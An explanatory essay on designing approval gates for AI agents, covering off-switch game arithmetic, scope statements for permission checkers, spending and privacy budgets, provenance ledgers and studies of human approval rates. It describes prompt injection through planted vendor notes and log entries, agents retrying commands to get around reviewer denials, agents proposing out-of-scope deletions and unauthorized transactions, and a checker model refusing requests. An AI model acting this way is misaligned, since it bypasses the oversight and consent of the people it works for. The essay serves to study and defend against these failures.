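*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a formal argument for asking a person before acting. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person, but it doesn't know U. Doing nothing is worth 0. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or reject it.

Suppose the person knows U and allows the action only when it isn't harmful. Then asking yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is

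E[max(U, 0)].

In every case, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average can't be lower than E[U], the value of acting, or 0, the value of doing nothing. Asking is strictly better than both if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

For example, suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

| Choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
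|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The whole gain comes from the person's ability to distinguish good actions from bad ones. Now suppose the person misreads the quote of a bad action and approves it with probability m. Each such mistake costs 20, and the action is bad 40% of the time, so asking is worth

6 − 0.4 × 20 × m = 6 − 8m.

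Asking is worse than doing nothing once m exceeds 0.75. At m = 1 it is worth −2, the same as acting without asking.

The limit of 0.75 depends on the stakes. If the bad outcome were −200, asking would be worth 6 − 80m, and the limit would fall to 0.075. In the music example, m is close to 1, which is above both limits, because almost any user with an idle plan of their own would read "the music plan" as that plan.

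Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered people who make a different kind of mistake. In their model, a person allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to the person and a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, the person allows an action worth −5 about 27% of the time and one worth −20 only about 2% of the time, so serious mistakes are rare. When a quote is misread, a larger harm doesn't make the mistake less likely, because the user is judging the wrong plan and doesn't consider the harm of losing the family plan.

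The argument also explains only why an agent that is unsure what the user wants should choose to ask. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when the person's judgement is imperfect, an agent that is sure what they want will not leave the decision to them. An agent that is certain "the music plan" means the family plan has no reason to ask. This is a good reason for a gate that holds the action however confident the agent is.

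### What the user needs to know before answering

The original game assumes that the person knows the action's true value. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, an agent has code that would delete files on a user's computer. The user knows which operating system version the computer runs, and the agent knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

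| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks "Run the code?" without mentioning the code's version. A user on version 1.0 would get an average payoff of −1 from running it, so they refuse. A user on version 2.0 would get an average of +2, so they approve. Always asking therefore yields an average payoff of 1. The pair would average 1.75 if the agent ran version 1.0 code without asking and asked only about version 2.0 code. So even with a perfectly rational user, always asking isn't the best policy here.

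If the quote includes the code's version, the user approves only matching code, and asking is worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2, more than either of the other policies. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the agent can pass on everything it has observed, leaving the decision to the user is at least as good as any other policy.

No real quote can include everything the agent has observed, but the example shows that it should include the facts that would change the user's answer. For the music plan, that means who has been using it.

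### What stating the scope changed

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested how much a clearer request helps permission checkers, the models that review an agent's actions in auto mode. They studied the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one example, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose. The agent proposes to delete another person's files, and the checker approves.

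Across 128 operations tasks, the agents proposed 143 actions outside the intended scope, and the three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of those they saw. In 132 of the 143 cases, neither the request nor anything the agent had read while working contained the rule that the action broke, so the checkers had no stated rule to enforce.

The researchers then added one statement of scope to each request. For the old files, the statement allowed deletion only in the development environment, and only of files that belonged to the user alex and to the component auth. The checkers judged the same actions again, with and without the statement.

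| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the checkers had not simply become stricter. Using a stronger model as the checker did not help in the same way. Codex and Qwen Code approved no fewer out-of-scope actions. Claude Code approved fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to answer many requests, and the product treats a refusal as a block.

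The most useful result for a confirmation protocol is that when the agents repeated all the tasks with the scope stated from the start, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Users who approve their own agent's work know whose files they meant, which the checkers did not. They can still overlook a bad proposal, but stating the scope clearly seems to keep many bad proposals from reaching them. Another approver, such as a manager, may be missing the same rules as the checkers.

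The scope statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always correct and complete. Yang and colleagues didn't test the partial or mistaken statements that real users would write. The out-of-scope actions also came from a single benchmark that was ambiguous by design. The study is strong evidence that stating the scope helps, but it doesn't show how to get users to state it.

### Comparing four remedies

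A designer can reduce misunderstandings by changing what the user sees, and these four changes address different problems.

| Remedy | For the music plan | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier in place of a name | "Plan 7731" | Which plan the gate will cancel |
| Contrast with alternatives | "The family plan. Your own plan would continue." | Which of several similar plans the user means |
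| Restated purpose | "To save money without anyone losing music they play" | Whether the action is still worth taking |
| Examples of what is excluded | "Keep anything the children use, such as the drawing app" | How far the request extends |

Identifiers are easy to include, since the gate needs one anyway to run the right action. They also help the agent stay in scope. In the study by Yang and colleagues, at most 3% of requests that named their targets led to an out-of-scope proposal, compared with 34% to 63% of those that gave a range of tickets. But an identifier means little to a reader who can't look it up. When agents proposed to cancel computing jobs by number, the checkers tested under a common procedure approved 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, even with the scope stated. They approved only 4% once they could also see the earlier output that showed whose jobs these were. A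 user who sees only "Cancel plan 7731" is in much the same position as the checkers without that output, so the quote should add the price, the users and the date of last use.

A contrast works best when words could refer to several things. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) found that speakers repair, expand or replace a description until both sides accept it. Clark and Brennan give the example of a listener who hears "that young gentleman from the park" and checks by offering a name, Joe Wright. A gate can similarly offer a choice, such as "End my own plan", "End the family plan" or "Keep both". The user's answer depends on which plan they have in mind, so it is evidence of understanding. If the user picks a plan the agent didn't propose, that is a new action, so the gate should fetch its fee and effects before running it.

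The gate can only offer a choice between alternatives it can find. It can get a list of every plan on the account from the provider, but that list won't include a plan under a partner's email address. Showing alternatives also helps little when there are forty similar files, because a rule about which ones to delete is easier to check than a list.

Restating the purpose is the only one of the four that directly addresses an action that fits the request but doesn't help. It is also the easiest to misuse, because an agent that writes the purpose next to each action can make almost any action sound sensible. The machine-checked proof described earlier assumes that the approver ignores the agent's explanations. In a safer design, the user approves a statement of purpose once, at the start, and the gate repeats those words in later quotes. The gate should put a relevant fact beside them, such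 as what the cancellation costs and saves, because "to save money" on its own would make the 15-dollar fee look worthwhile.

Exclusions have the best evidence, since the scope statements that Yang and colleagues tested worked by limiting what the agent could touch. They suit the start of a task, when the user is reviewing a whole plan, and users reject plans far more often than single actions. But nobody can list everything they want to keep, for the same reasons that no contract can cover every situation. An agent might also treat a short list of examples as complete and assume that everything else is permitted. The designer can pair each example with a general rule and have the agent ask about cases the rule doesn't clearly cover.

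Whoever approves actions should also treat a breach of scope as enough reason to refuse. In one test where the scope was stated, Codex's checker rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized but only medium in risk, and approved 16 of them. The reasons it gave usually included that the action was small or easy to reverse. A user might reason the same way about a cheap subscription that belongs to someone else.

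All four remedies make quotes longer, and most actions need none of them. The gate can leave out the contrast unless the account holds another item of the same kind, and leave out the cost comparison unless there is a fee.

### The cancelled family plan

On Monday the agent asks the user what "unused" means before proposing any cancellations. The user replies that a subscription is unused if nobody in the household has used it for 90 days, and that the aim is to save money. The gate stores both statements. The agent now has to check everyone's activity, which should stop it from proposing to cancel the family plan.

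It then proposes to cancel the user's own plan. The gate finds two music plans on the account and shows this:

"You have two music plans. Your own plan (2208) costs 5 dollars a month, was last played in May and ends by itself in two months. Ending it now would cost 15 dollars and save 10. The family plan (7731) costs 17 dollars a month, and four people played music on it this week. You wanted to save money. Which plan should I end now?"

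The user chooses "Keep both" and lets the old plan run out. If the agent had proposed the family plan by mistake, the user would have seen the same two descriptions and could hardly have confused them.

The designer can promise that the gate never cancels a music plan without first listing every other music plan on the account and showing who has used each one. The usage information comes from the provider's records, which can mislead. If a grandparent's speaker plays music through the user's own plan, the provider may record the user as the listener. The user might then mistake that activity for an error, cancel the plan, and learn only afterward that the grandparent was using it.

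## Checking the total of many approved steps

In the subscription example, the user approved eight cancellation fees of 15 dollars each but would not have accepted the total of 120 dollars. This is cumulative harm, which several approved actions cause together but none causes alone.

The user approved spending 15 dollars eight times but never approved the total of 120 dollars, because nobody asked about it. *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (Solove, 2013) describes a similar gap in privacy law. The law has people decide about each use of their data separately, but many privacy harms arise when data from different organizations is combined over time. Solove argues that people can assess the costs and benefits better when they consider them cumulatively.

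### How harmless steps combine

Some costs simply add. Each fee takes 15 dollars whatever the others do, so anyone who knows the eight fees knows the total.

Other harms begin only when a total crosses a threshold. If the household's account holds 110 dollars, the first seven fees cause no trouble and the eighth overdraws it. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has permission to restart a service. A planted log entry makes the agent restart it repeatedly. Each restart is permitted, but together they can keep the service unavailable.

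Two actions can also be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose an agent copies customer records to an internal server, and later opens that server to the internet so that a colleague can download a manual, which also exposes the records. He and Yu (2026) argue in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* that an agent can cause a serious failure by opening a firewall, expanding an account's permissions, rolling back a service and exporting logs, even if someone approved each step.

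Information often combines this way. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of an employer who can look up how many employees are being treated for cancer. The number alone doesn't identify anyone. But if it rises on the day an employee takes off for a medical appointment, the employer can guess that the employee is being treated for cancer.

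A running total is enough for the fees, and for the restarts if the gate counts minutes of downtime. It doesn't help with the customer records, because copying them and opening the server each do no harm separately, so neither step adds to the total.

### What a limit on each step is worth

If the harms of individual steps add up and no step causes more than h, then n steps cause at most n × h. With a limit of 15 dollars per step, eight steps can cost 120 dollars and 200 steps can cost 3,000. A limit per step therefore caps the total only if there is also a limit on the number of steps.

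If actions interact, the total harm can exceed even n × h. Copying the records and opening the server each cause no harm alone, so h = 0 and the bound is 0, but together they expose the customers.

The bound works again if h limits the harm that each step adds to what has already happened. Write H(a₁, …, aₖ) for the harm after the first k actions, with no harm before the first. Then

H(a₁, …, aₙ) = Σ [H(a₁, …, aₖ) − H(a₁, …, aₖ₋₁)],

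where the sum runs over k from 1 to n. Each bracket is the harm that step k adds, and all the intermediate terms cancel. If every bracket is at most h, the total is at most n × h, however the actions interact. But an approver can judge the added harm only if the quote includes the relevant history, such as the remaining balance or the records already on the server.

Small risks accumulate too. Suppose each approved step has a 0.5% chance of causing harm that its quote doesn't mention, and the steps are independent. The chance of at least one such harm in 200 steps is

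1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Perfect approval doesn't reduce this 63%, because the quotes contain nothing to reject. To keep the chance below 1% over 200 steps, the designer would have to cut the risk per step to about 0.005%, a hundredth of what it was.

Real steps are rarely independent, because the same model and tools carry them out. If one hidden flaw makes either all 200 steps fail or none, the chance of any harm is only 0.5%. If no two steps ever fail in the same run, the chance rises to 100%. In both cases, as with independent steps, the expected number of harmful steps is one. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a proposed system for deciding how closely to check each action, uses the same fact. If pₜ is the chance that step t fails and cₜ is the harm if it does, the expected total harm is Σ pₜcₜ, whether or not the failures are related.

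### A running budget for the fees

The simplest remedy for the fees is a budget. On Monday the gate prompts the user for the most they are willing to pay in total cancellation fees, and the user enters 100 dollars. Before each cancellation, the gate adds the new fee to the total so far and allows the cancellation only if the new total is at most 100 dollars.

Six fees bring the total to 90 dollars. The seventh would bring it to 105, so the gate blocks that cancellation and, for the same reason, the eighth. The total starts at zero and every increase must pass the check, so the total can't exceed 100 dollars, whatever the agent proposes.

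The gate also has to handle requests that are open at the same time. Suppose the user has paid five fees, 75 dollars in all, and two more quotes are waiting. Either one alone would bring the total to 90 and pass the check, but together they would bring it to 105. The gate should reserve the money for a fee when it shows the quote, and release it if the user refuses.

Because the gate blocked two cancellations, those subscriptions will renew on Friday. The budget went to whichever cancellations the agent proposed first, though the seventh might have saved far more than the first. The gate should report the block at once, while the user can still raise the limit or cancel by hand. The agent could also look for a cheaper option, such as switching off a renewal without ending the plan early. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) uses a similar approach with a budget for estimated risk. When a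 step would exceed the remaining budget, the system generates an alternative action and checks that instead.

### What a budget needs

A budget needs a quantity that the gate can measure, a complete record of what has been used, and a rule for adding up the entries. The gate can easily measure dollars spent, emails sent or files deleted, but not damage to a reputation. A designer could count messages to clients instead, but an insult would then count the same as a polite reminder, though it can do far more damage.

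Du and colleagues' system takes total limits from the user's request, such as "at most 3 emails", and blocks any action that would exceed them. It also sets thresholds for tool calls, actions that change something, and the amount of text the model processes, based on earlier harmless runs of similar tasks. By default, 95% of those runs stayed within each threshold. When an agent passes a threshold, the system pauses the action, asks the agent to reconsider and raises the threshold by half. A threshold of 20 actions becomes 30 and then 45, so it serves as a warning but doesn't guarantee a maximum.

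On the hardest of four benchmarks, the system reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 38.7% to 16.5%. The system also restricts which tools and recipients the agent may use, so this result doesn't show how much checking totals contributed.

A designer might prefer to budget the risk itself, but then someone has to estimate the risk of each step. Zhang and colleagues prove that expected harm stays within a budget if the estimate for each step is at least as high as that step's true expected harm. Estimates that are only right on average don't meet this condition, because some are too low.

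Adding a risk budget in the simulation raised the share of tasks with serious harm from 7.02% to 11.82%, with the same amount of computing. Once the budget was full, the system used its checks on low-risk actions late in the task. The version with the budget also sent only half as many actions to a person, which saved some human effort. The simulation assumed how well each check works, and real checks may differ. Still, a budget of guessed risks is much weaker than a dollar budget, because the gate can read each dollar amount from the bill.

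### One budget for many agents

A complete record has to include every agent that spends from the same budget. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a company that tolerates 250,000 dollars of possible loss in a trading day and has fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to 50,000 dollars. On most days the agents buy at different times and stay well within that limit, but then a supplier's price alert gives them all a reason to buy at once.

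Every order stayed within its own limit, but the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 simulated runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. The same limits were safe with ten agents, but with a thousand the company exceeded its tolerance by a factor of 48. A designer who tests a protocol with only a few agents could easily miss this problem.

In Mohammadi's remedy, software that the agents can't influence reserves 52% of the price from the shared budget before each order. This is a cautious estimate of what the company would lose after cancellations and refunds. The software checks the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the company, and refuses the order if it would exhaust any of them. With this remedy, none of the 300 runs exceeded the tolerance. Splitting a large transfer into small ones didn't help an attacker, because together they used up as much of the budget as the large transfer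 would have.

An emergency stop that reacts to losses worked less well. When losses were observed after a delay, they reached 2.2 times the tolerance before everything stopped, because the orders had already gone out.

The shared budget let through only 14% of the purchases in the rush, and ordinary purchases afterwards had to wait until it refilled. But when the budget reset after each period, an attacker who spread a campaign over three periods got 72% of it through. Similarly, a household limit of 100 dollars a month allows 1,200 dollars a year.

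The guarantee also depends on the recorded prices being correct. When the software charged half the proper amount per order, 32% of runs exceeded the tolerance. When the price alert also made refunds harder to get, 59% exceeded it, although the ledger still showed money left. Mohammadi therefore separates a limit on recorded charges, which the software can enforce, from a limit on actual losses, which also needs correct prices.

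### Privacy budgets and a proved adding rule

Fees can be totaled with ordinary arithmetic. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published statistic can reveal about one person, has a less obvious but proven rule for adding. According to NIST, the US standards agency, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used differential privacy successfully.

The usual method adds random noise to each answer. Let M(x) be the noisy answer from database x, and let x′ be the same database with one person's data changed. The method is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible answer y,

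e^(−ε) ≤ P[M(x) = y] / P[M(x′) = y] ≤ e^ε.

When ε is small, the answer is almost equally likely with either version of the person's data, so it reveals little about them.

Suppose the system publishes k answers with independent noise, and answer j has privacy parameter εⱼ. Because the noise is independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of the separate probabilities. The ratio for the set is then a product of k ratios, each at most e^(εⱼ), so it is at most e^(ε₁ + … + εₖ). The lower bound works the same way. The privacy losses add, so ten answers at ε = 0.1 use up a budget of 1. Steinke gives an example in which the loss equals the sum exactly, so no smaller total would be safe in general.

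The proof covers every way of combining the answers, including the employer's comparison of two counts. Because each answer contains noise, the harm from combining them can be calculated by adding up an amount for each answer. Most agent actions can't be handled this way, because they can't be made slightly random. A firewall change is one example.

An agent usually chooses its next step after seeing the last result, and a rule for adding up losses can fail when steps are chosen this way. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) proved that simple addition still works when someone chooses each step's privacy loss limit, ε, along the way. A program can therefore add up these limits and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

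Rogers and colleagues also found that a sharper theorem can give a total that is too low when the number of answers or their ε values are chosen along the way. The theorem puts the loss from 100 answers at ε = 0.1 at about 6.3 instead of 10, if the designer accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a larger loss, but it assumes that the number of answers and their ε values were fixed in advance. Rogers and colleagues found a valid stopping rule with a somewhat looser bound, and *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) later gave one essentially as tight as the sharper theorem's. Designers of other budgets should check for the same mistake, because an agent rarely fixes its steps in advance.

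### The self-torturer

Showing the user a running total may not be enough. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes someone who wears a medical device that passes an electric current through the body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week the wearer may either stay at the same setting or receive 10,000 dollars for moving up one, but may never go back down.

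The wearer can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each move seems to bring more money without more pain. But settings far apart do feel different. At 1,000, the wearer has ten million dollars and is in so much pain that they would return it all to be back at 0. They therefore prefer the first setting to the last, even though they prefer each setting to the one before it.

Every week the wearer may try out the other settings before choosing, so they know where the sequence leads. Even so, a perfect approver in this position could approve all thousand steps, because no single step seems harmful.

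Quinn's answer is to choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this explains only the mistake of someone who abandons a plan, while a wearer who never made one and ends up at 1,000 has also gone wrong. White also discusses Tenenbaum and Raffman's reply that a whole pattern of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is. A fairly pain-free life is a vague goal, and no particular step defeats it.

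White finds that reply incomplete too, and proposes judging each choice by the plans that would have been reasonable at the start, whether or not the person made any plan. Defenders of standard rational choice theory reject the setup's assumption that moving up one setting is always reasonable.

Quinn's advice works in practice even if White is right about the theory, so a designer doesn't have to settle their dispute. The user should set the limit before the first fee, when no particular subscription is tempting them to go a little further. If they don't set one, the gate can propose a reasonable default, much as White's answer suggests. When spending reaches the limit, the gate should ask for a new overall limit and show everything the user has already spent. It shouldn't offer a button that adds 15 dollars each time, because that would recreate Quinn's device.

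### Tracking where a file came from

Budgets don't catch harmful combinations, so the gate has to examine how the steps are connected. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

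The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks normal. Even a perfect approver who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

The paper's remedy, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, records where the contents of each file came from. Software outside the agent's control logs every operation. When the agent writes a file, the ledger gives it the origins of everything that went into it:

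origins(new file) ⊇ origins(input 1) ∪ … ∪ origins(input k).

This is deliberately cautious, since the agent may have read the raw rows without copying any of them. Before the file is sent, a monitor compares the file's origins with the user's restriction. The result is "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

The approval screen shows the restriction in the user's own words, along with the exact file and recipient. It then shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the log entries that support this. The user decides whether sending the file would break the restriction.

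The researchers compared this screen with the three simpler ones described earlier. Eighty unpaid volunteers took part, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for a total of 960.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
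| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged by the ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so the difference in unsafe approvals between them measures the effect of the arrangement alone. After adjustment, that difference was −7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to 3.8. The ledger's arrangement may therefore have prevented many unsafe approvals or none. The researchers did not preregister their analysis, and they call it exploratory.

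If a guarantee assumes perfect approval, the plain log would work as well as the ledger, because a perfect approver would work out the connection from it. The ledger's arrangement matters only for real approvers, who may miss the connection.

The ledger showed no advantage when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a chain that runs through several files, and that a diagram might work better.

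The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the researchers tested the monitor separately. It flagged 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. On 120 harmless cases, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. It caught 95.0% of the violations visible in a single action and 86.2% of those that depended on earlier steps. The second figure fell to 60.0% without the links between files and to 20.0% without the record of earlier steps.

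The researchers also let the monitor block actions, with no person involved. Without blocking, two agents running on small models carried out unauthorized actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacked runs. With blocking, they did so in 6 and 7, and each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

Missing records did more damage. When the monitor received only part of the log, it caught 63.8% of the violations that depended on earlier steps. Because it also blocked every "unknown", the agent completed only 76.7% of its harmless tasks. The log will often have such gaps when an agent works across several companies' services, so the designer should check which services report their actions before relying on this method.

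### Approving the plan or the steps

A user who approves a whole plan can judge the total before the agent acts. A plan for the subscriptions could show that the eight cancellations cost 120 dollars together. With separate quotes, the user has already paid 90 dollars when the seventh quote arrives.

An agent's actions may differ from its plan. The invoice agent's plan would have said "Send summary totals to the auditor", and the user would rightly have approved it. The planted note changed the contents of the file afterwards, and only a check of the actual steps could have caught the change.

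People also misjudge plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The study varied how much people took part in the planning and in the execution. Taking part helped them repair flawed plans and fix mistakes during execution, but it also required more mental effort, lowered their confidence in their decisions, and made the plan worse in some tasks. The paper suggests that plausible-looking plans led people to trust the agent when it was wrong.

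Checking every step is also tiring. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a small preliminary study in which one of eight participants would rather have done the task alone than check each of the agent's steps. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, when one early mistake could have spoiled everything after it.

Zhou and colleagues then built a model that places checks where they minimize the expected total time, including the time to find a mistake, correct it and redo the later steps. In a study of 48 people, they compared this schedule with a single check at the end. The checks along the way reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them.

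The model counts only time, because people could always redo the work, so it can't be used to decide where to stop before a payment or deletion that nobody can undo. It also suits agents that make many mistakes. As agents become more reliable, the fastest schedule will have fewer checks, but a rare mistake in a large payment will cost as much as before.

A designer can combine the two. The user approves the plan with its overall limits and sees a separate quote for any step that is hard to undo. The gate checks every step against the remaining budget and the recorded origins of the data, and sends the step back to the user if it departs from the plan.

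For the subscriptions, the gate would look up all the fees on Monday, before the agent cancels anything, and show one list:

"Eight of these cancellations carry a fee, 120 dollars in total. Your limit is 100 dollars. Which ones should I leave active?"

The user sees what each cancellation would save next to its fee. One subscription would renew for only 18 dollars, so paying 15 to cancel it makes little sense. The user keeps that subscription and another cheap one, which brings the total fees down to 90 dollars. On Wednesday, after five fees have been paid, the gate rechecks the sixth, which has risen to 30 dollars. The total would now be 105 dollars, so the gate holds the cancellation and prompts the user again.

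## Measuring how well real people approve

The guarantees so far assume perfect approval, but real approvers miss some harmful requests. To assess a protocol that real people use, a designer has to replace that assumption with the share of harmful requests that people refuse.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic published a large study of how people respond to permission prompts in August 2026, when it announced automated review as the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous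 command could not run.

The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode, an automated review, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers approved 800 of the commands that auto mode blocked and refused only 6 that it allowed.

Early in a session, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they caught about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, because people who answer many similar prompts stop reading them. But testers who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses early in a session, when testers had seen few prompts.

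The 13.6% figure may not apply elsewhere. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the announcement promoting it. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read a command than an engineer whose database is at stake. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and a model may recognize such commands more easily than ones that are harmful only in context.

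### What users do in their own work

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code prompts, mentioned earlier, comes from real use. An earlier figure, from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was 93%. Neither rate is proof that users are careless, because if one prompt in a hundred were harmful, a perfect approver would still approve 99%.

By contrast, users reject 39% of plans, so they evidently read them and have opinions about them. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how many would notice a dangerous step.

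Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm at least this severe that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

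This comparison is weaker than the experiment. Nobody assigned users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. If those systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the percentage for auto mode falls even though there is no less harm. The model that graded the sessions may also miss the same kinds of harm as the model that reviews actions in auto mode.

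### A formula for harmful actions stopped

A harmful action has to trigger a prompt before a person can refuse it. Let g be the share of harmful actions that trigger a prompt, and c the share of those that the approver catches. Then

share of harmful actions stopped = g × c.

Suppose the protocol prompts a person for 90% of harmful actions (g = 0.9, an illustrative value) and people refuse 13.6% of those (c = 0.136, from Anthropic's experiment). Of 1,000 harmful actions, 100 run without a prompt, people approve about 778, and people refuse about 122. The protocol therefore stops about 12% of harmful actions, which is the product of g and c.

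By the same formula, raising g from 0.9 to 1 would stop only about 14 more actions in the thousand, while raising c from 0.136 to 0.236 would stop 90 more. A designer with these numbers should therefore work on the quotes and the approvers before adding to the list of protected actions.

Even with perfect approval decisions, c would only equal the share of prompts whose quotes reveal the harm to the person reading them. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, so its 0.136 mostly reflects inattention or poor judgement. In a product with vague quotes, c could be even lower.

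The formula also assumes that an agent stops trying after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after someone denies a request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, measured how often models tried to get around denials from an automated reviewer. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. If the agent can cause the same harm by a path that needs no approval, the designer should count that harm as not stopped.

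### How often agents ask

If a gate uses a fixed list, g is the share of harmful actions that the list covers. If the model decides when to ask, someone has to test the model to find g.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports such a test of models that operate a computer under a written confirmation policy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for general confirmations. If each score is the share of cases in which the model asked when it should have, the illustrative 0.9 is a little low for this kind of work. Raising g to 0.98 while keeping c at 0.136 would bring the share stopped to 13.3%, hardly more than before.

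These scores are only a rough guide to g. They measure whether the model follows the confirmation policy, so a harmful action that the policy doesn't mention wouldn't lower them. The policy also relies on the model to ask for confirmation. The scores therefore give no assurance about a model that has lost the policy, as Summer Yue's email agent lost its instruction to ask, or one that is following an attacker's instructions.

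The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reports outcomes from tasks in simulated workplaces. OpenAI made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, and ran them with and without the confirmation policy.

| Model and outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
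| GPT-6 Astra, any misaligned outcome | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorized transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy helped the older model far more than it helped Astra, which already avoided most of these mistakes. The table doesn't give g, because a model can avoid a bad outcome either by asking first or by not attempting the action. But Astra still made some unauthorized transactions even with a policy telling it when to ask, so a designer who relies on the model to ask shouldn't set g to 1.

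Users also lower g. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. If harmful actions were spread evenly across sessions, those sessions alone would reduce a g of 0.9 to about 0.68 and the share of harmful actions stopped to about 9%.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports of damaged files. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompting, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). Paying closer attention to prompts would not have helped the users who had turned them off.

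### Why c varies so much

Other studies have found much higher values of c. In the comparison of four approval screens described earlier, volunteers refused between 45% and 76% of unsafe requests, depending on the screen.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

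Several differences could explain the gap between that figure and Anthropic's 13.6%. Yan's participants read descriptions in plain language, such as a request to read recent bank transactions, while Anthropic's testers read commands. Yan's sessions were also short, and more than a third of the actions in them were overreach, while only one prompt per session was dangerous in Anthropic's study. People may read more carefully when they keep finding something to refuse. Most prompts in real work are harmless, as they were in Anthropic's study.

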